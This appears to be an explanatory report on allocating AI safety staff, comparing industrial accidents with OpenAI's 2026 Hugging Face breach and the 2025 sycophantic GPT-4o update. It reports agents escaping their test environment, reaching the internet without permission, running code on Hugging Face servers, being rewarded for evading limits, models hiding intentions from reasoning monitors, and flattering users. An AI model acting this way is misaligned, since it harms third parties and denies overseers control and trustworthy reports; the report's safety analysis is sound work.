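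A smaller trial shows that a few outsiders can find a lot in a short time. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, to examine its monitoring of AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

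All four new assignments concentrate on alignment and its safeguards, and none covers biological weapons, bias or emotional dependence. The programme could still help with those hazards if it frees OpenAI to move some of its own alignment staff to them, but nothing in it requires OpenAI to do so. Assessors also come from the same small pool of specialists. A METR researcher who works at OpenAI for four months can't work at another developer during that time, so the arrangement eases OpenAI's shortage more than the field's.

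The main criticism is that outside evaluators lack the "employee-like access" Altman promised them in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

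Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't control so much of what its assessors investigate. It notes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself concedes this point in a footnote.

For allocation, these limits matter most when nobody is responsible for a hazard. An assessor with a fixed assignment can tell OpenAI whether an alignment test is good, but is less likely to learn that nobody has opened the complaints about dependence since June, because such things come up in ordinary conversation with staff. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company that brings in assessors therefore still has to look for neglected hazards itself.

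### A rule for moving people

A lead can settle most of the argument about moving staff before the emergency happens. The rule needs four parts:

1. The trigger is an event that anyone can check, such as a model reaching outside its test environment or complaints about emotional dependence doubling in a month.
2. The owner is one named person who can move a stated number of people within a working day. A named deputy can do it when the owner is away.
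3. The staffing floor is the number of hours a week that the work left behind keeps, with the name of the person who will spend them.
4. The review date is when the transferred people go back, unless the owner extends the move in writing.

Suppose one of the ten-person team's models escapes its test environment. The next morning, the safety lead moves the three reserve staff and the person who works on biased answers to containment. A deputy still spends one day a week on bias, reading complaints, and can ask for help if their number rises sharply. After six weeks, all four return to their previous roles unless the lead writes down why they should stay.

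The owner shouldn't need the agreement of the executive whose launch will suffer, because that person has the strongest reason to refuse. Triggers also have to come early enough for staff to learn the work and finish it before it is needed. OpenAI's capability thresholds already determine when stronger safeguards must be in place, so a company could transfer staff at a level somewhat below each threshold.

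A trigger that fires too often also does harm. If each person loses a week learning the new job and another picking up the old one again, a six-week move adds five useful weeks of work on the new hazard and takes seven from the old one. The lead can test a proposed trigger on last year's records. It is too sensitive if it would have fired every month and too strict if it would have missed the worst incident.

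The owner should start the review with the hazard that lost staff. If unread complaints about it have piled up or its tests are out of date, the minimum staffing level was too low, and someone should return to that work even if the emergency isn't over.

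## Accidents that exposed a wrong division of effort

After a serious accident, investigators can read a company's records and question its staff, so they often learn which hazards it was really working on. Four accidents, two in older industries and two at OpenAI, each exposed a different mistake in dividing safety effort. This evidence is biased because nobody investigates companies that neglected the same hazards but were lucky enough to avoid an accident. Accidents can therefore show how neglect leads to harm, but not how often it does.

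### Texas City refinery, 2005

BP emphasised personal safety at its five US refineries, which meant preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Its injury rates improved significantly. The company put less emphasis on process safety, the work of preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. Process safety includes inspecting equipment, controlling pressure and keeping alarms working, and a refinery can neglect these for years before anyone gets hurt.

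On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken lower injury rates for evidence that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident, which created a "false sense of confidence".

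BP had many people supporting process safety at different levels, so a headcount probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. Its refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety. Plant managers had wide discretion, changed jobs often, and hadn't been told clearly what the company expected of them on process safety. BP's own standards covered equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations, but the company didn't make sure that refineries met them on time.

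Head office had also overloaded refinery staff with many well-meant initiatives, and the Baker Panel thought this might have made process safety worse. A new safety programme can therefore take effort away from an old one, even if nobody changes teams.

The panel's report can't show that the division of effort caused the explosion, because the panel's charter barred it from investigating causes. The panel, which BP paid for, studied all five refineries, mostly during 2006, and couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board did investigate the causes and blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. Its finding is consistent with the panel's account but doesn't establish how many people BP should have moved.

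BP's mistake was to use ordinary injuries as a measure of process safety. The case also doesn't show that BP did too much to prevent those injuries. Cutting the work on slips and falls would have made an explosion less likely only if BP had put the time into process safety.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

American nuclear regulators in the 1970s concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. A large break drains the water so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. Engineers studied this accident at length and designed plants to survive it.

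Smaller leaks and the operators who would have to handle them got much less attention. A small leak develops slowly, which gives operators time to fix it or make it worse. Many people in the industry assumed that a plant that could survive the largest break was at little risk from a smaller one.

The accident on 28 March 1979 happened in four steps:

1. A relief valve opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.
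2. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.
3. Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators thought the system was getting too full, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
4. The water level fell below the top of the fuel for long periods, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

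Little radiation escaped, and investigators expected its effect on physical health to be negligible. The main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress among people living nearby. The estimated cost was between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, assuming the plant could be repaired.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too little attention to leaks of this size. It also found several missed warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. This did not lead to a serious accident because the reactor was running at 9% power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote that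 the same event at full power could quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns, but nobody passed clear instructions on to the plants.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had a better ranking of the hazards in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which had taken three years, 70 person-years of work and about $4 million. The study concluded that the risks to the public from reactor accidents were "comparatively small". But according to the Kemeny Commission, it also showed that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones plants had to be designed for, and could have the same consequences. The NRC made no systematic use of the study when it reviewed designs, and the reassuring overall conclusion may have made the finding about small breaks easier to ignore.

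The plant's preparations for the largest accident didn't fully cover this one. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that after a large break, hydrogen wouldn't build up significantly in the containment building for weeks. But the small leak produced enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion within ten hours.

Better planning for small leaks might not have been enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The work on large breaks may still have been worthwhile, since plants might have been much less safe without it.

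The Commission's claim that such an accident "should have been expected" also needs care. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by then. If an accident happens once every 400 reactor-years on average, the chance of running for 400 without one is still about 37%. The accident is consistent with the study's estimate, but a single event can't confirm it.

### Why the two cases point in opposite directions

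Texas City seems to show that a company should worry less about everyday harms and more about rare disasters, while Three Mile Island suggests that planning for the worst disaster leaves a plant open to small failures. As with Heinrich's pyramid of accidents, the importance of a small event depends on whether it is connected to the large one. A valve that sticks open can lead to a reactor core melting, whereas a worker tripping doesn't normally set off an explosion.

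At both sites, people failed to guard well enough against a severe accident. BP relied on a measure that had little to do with explosions. The NRC considered the right outcome, core damage, but concentrated on the most dramatic way it could happen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a melted core does 10,000 units of harm. Large breaks cause one every 100,000 years of operation, and small leaks cause one every 10,000 years. The expected harm is then 0.1 units a year from large breaks and 1 unit a year from small leaks. Somebody who ranks the two by the size of the hole will put large breaks first, although small leaks cause ten times as much expected harm.

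Three Mile Island therefore supports listing all the routes to a central harm, including the boring ones, much more strongly than it supports spreading staff over every minor hazard. For the team of ten, a user who gets the model to invent a book title is more like the worker who trips, while an agent that finds an unapproved way around a broken tool is more like the valve, because the same behavior could take it out of its test environment.

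### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI was already paying attention to cybersecurity hazards when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had classed cybersecurity as a Tracked Category, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

OpenAI neglected the danger of the test itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says that its monitoring had concentrated on models used by its own staff and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The monitors didn't run on these evaluations. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to find out what the tested models could do.

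Staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. The dates in the table come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems didn't know how much this mattered |
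| 27 June | A security alert about suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4 and 5 July | An outage caused by the agents' activity | Staff closed one known weakness, repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Between the events in the last two rows, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios.

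OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found problems that monitoring doesn't fix. During training, some agents had received rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, which may have taught them to do it more. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI says it is expanding its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

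The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI should have assigned more people to this hazard. At least two warnings reached staff before the break-in, so part of the failure lay in who understood the warnings and who had the authority to act on them. If the company underestimated the model, extra staff would have helped only if one of them had corrected the estimate.

The claim about the current monitors also concerns past events, and OpenAI tested it itself. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. The current system might have caught the agents without that knowledge, but this test can't show whether it would have.

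Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises that mostly covered events from 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the missed warnings in May and June. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some safety experts thought the models might already have crossed the line at which OpenAI's own policy called for a pause. Those experts were outside the company and made this judgement about a month before OpenAI published its technical account.

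### What the new monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that the overhead of its new monitoring is roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

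The 20% applies only to the computing that the monitoring system covers. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing this is. If it were half, monitoring would add 10% to the total, and if it were a tenth, 2%. A spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

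Whether this is good value depends on how much harm it prevents, which nobody knows. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites outside estimates that the computing needed to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. If the monitored work cost $100 million a year, monitoring it would cost $20 million. To pay for itself through avoided investigations alone, the system would have to prevent between about one and five such incidents a year. This calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face, the delays to OpenAI's research and the chance of something much worse, any of which could matter more than the investigation.

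The rule for responding to alerts may matter as much as the computing power used for monitoring. In June, the on-call staff looked at the alert and saw no need to stop. Now, staff must pause the work after a top-priority alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule requires almost no computing power, but it will waste a lot of research time if false alarms are common.

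Monitoring a model's written reasoning has limits, because the reasoning doesn't always show what the model is trying to do. The Next Web points to OpenAI's earlier finding that this monitoring can lead a model to hide its intentions. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make this less likely.

We also can't treat all of this monitoring as a response to the accident. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking arrived at about the same time, so OpenAI might have added much of the monitoring anyway.

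### ChatGPT and users in distress, 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's pre-release safety checks focused on direct harm by malicious users and the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework. They also covered how models responded to questions about suicide and health, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of release decisions.

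On 25 April 2025, about ten days after dropping persuasion from that framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published a fairly frank account on 2 May. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't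 been a primary focus of its safety work. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so each share comes to about 1.2 million people. If staff spent two minutes on each person in just one of the groups, they would need 40,000 hours a week, or 1,000 full-time employees, so most of the protection has to come from how the model behaves.

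OpenAI then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. By its own estimate, a recent update had cut the number of responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80% in the areas it had worked on. OpenAI had given the hazard higher priority, but frontier safety frameworks still left it out at the end of that year.

The October figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it's free and available at any hour, and it may help some of them. The figures also can't measure the effect of the sycophantic update, which was live for only a few days, months before the period they cover. Such conversations are rare enough that small errors in detecting them could change the totals a lot.

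The claims made in lawsuits are stronger. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death, and other families later filed similar suits. OpenAI denied responsibility. The teenager died two weeks before the April update, so even if his parents are right, their case is evidence about earlier versions of the model. A safety lead shouldn't count these allegations as findings, but can still take the suits as a reason to look hard at the hazard.

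### Warning signs to check

A team can look for the same patterns in its own records. Discovering a new kind of failure isn't a bad sign in itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures, as a team should. It would be more worrying if someone had recorded the failures and the company had not acted on them.

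Most organisations will probably find one or two of these signs, and none of them proves that the division of effort is wrong. If several concern the same hazard, the lead should compare the hours spent on that hazard with the harm it could do. A small team might begin by listing everywhere its most capable model runs, which may take only an afternoon.

| Warning sign | Case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
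| Managers cite an improving number that has little to do with the worst harm | Texas City | Ask someone to write down, step by step, how the number would change before a disaster |
| New programmes keep arriving and old safety tasks are overdue | Texas City | Count overdue inspections or tests before approving another programme |
| Several people have reported the same small failure, and instructions haven't changed | Three Mile Island | Follow the last five reports until they reach a decision or disappear |
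| The organisation's own risk study disagrees with its work plan | Three Mile Island | Put the study's ranking next to the staff hours for each hazard |
| The most capable model runs somewhere without monitoring | Hugging Face | List every training run, test and internal tool that uses it, and mark the gaps |
| Staff let work continue after an alert without recording why | Hugging Face | Read the last ten alerts and look for a written reason |
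| Expert testers are uneasy, but good scores decide the launch | ChatGPT | Find the last launch that a tester's objection delayed |
| Researchers study a hazard, but their results can't affect a release | ChatGPT | Ask which result would stop the next launch, and who would stop it |
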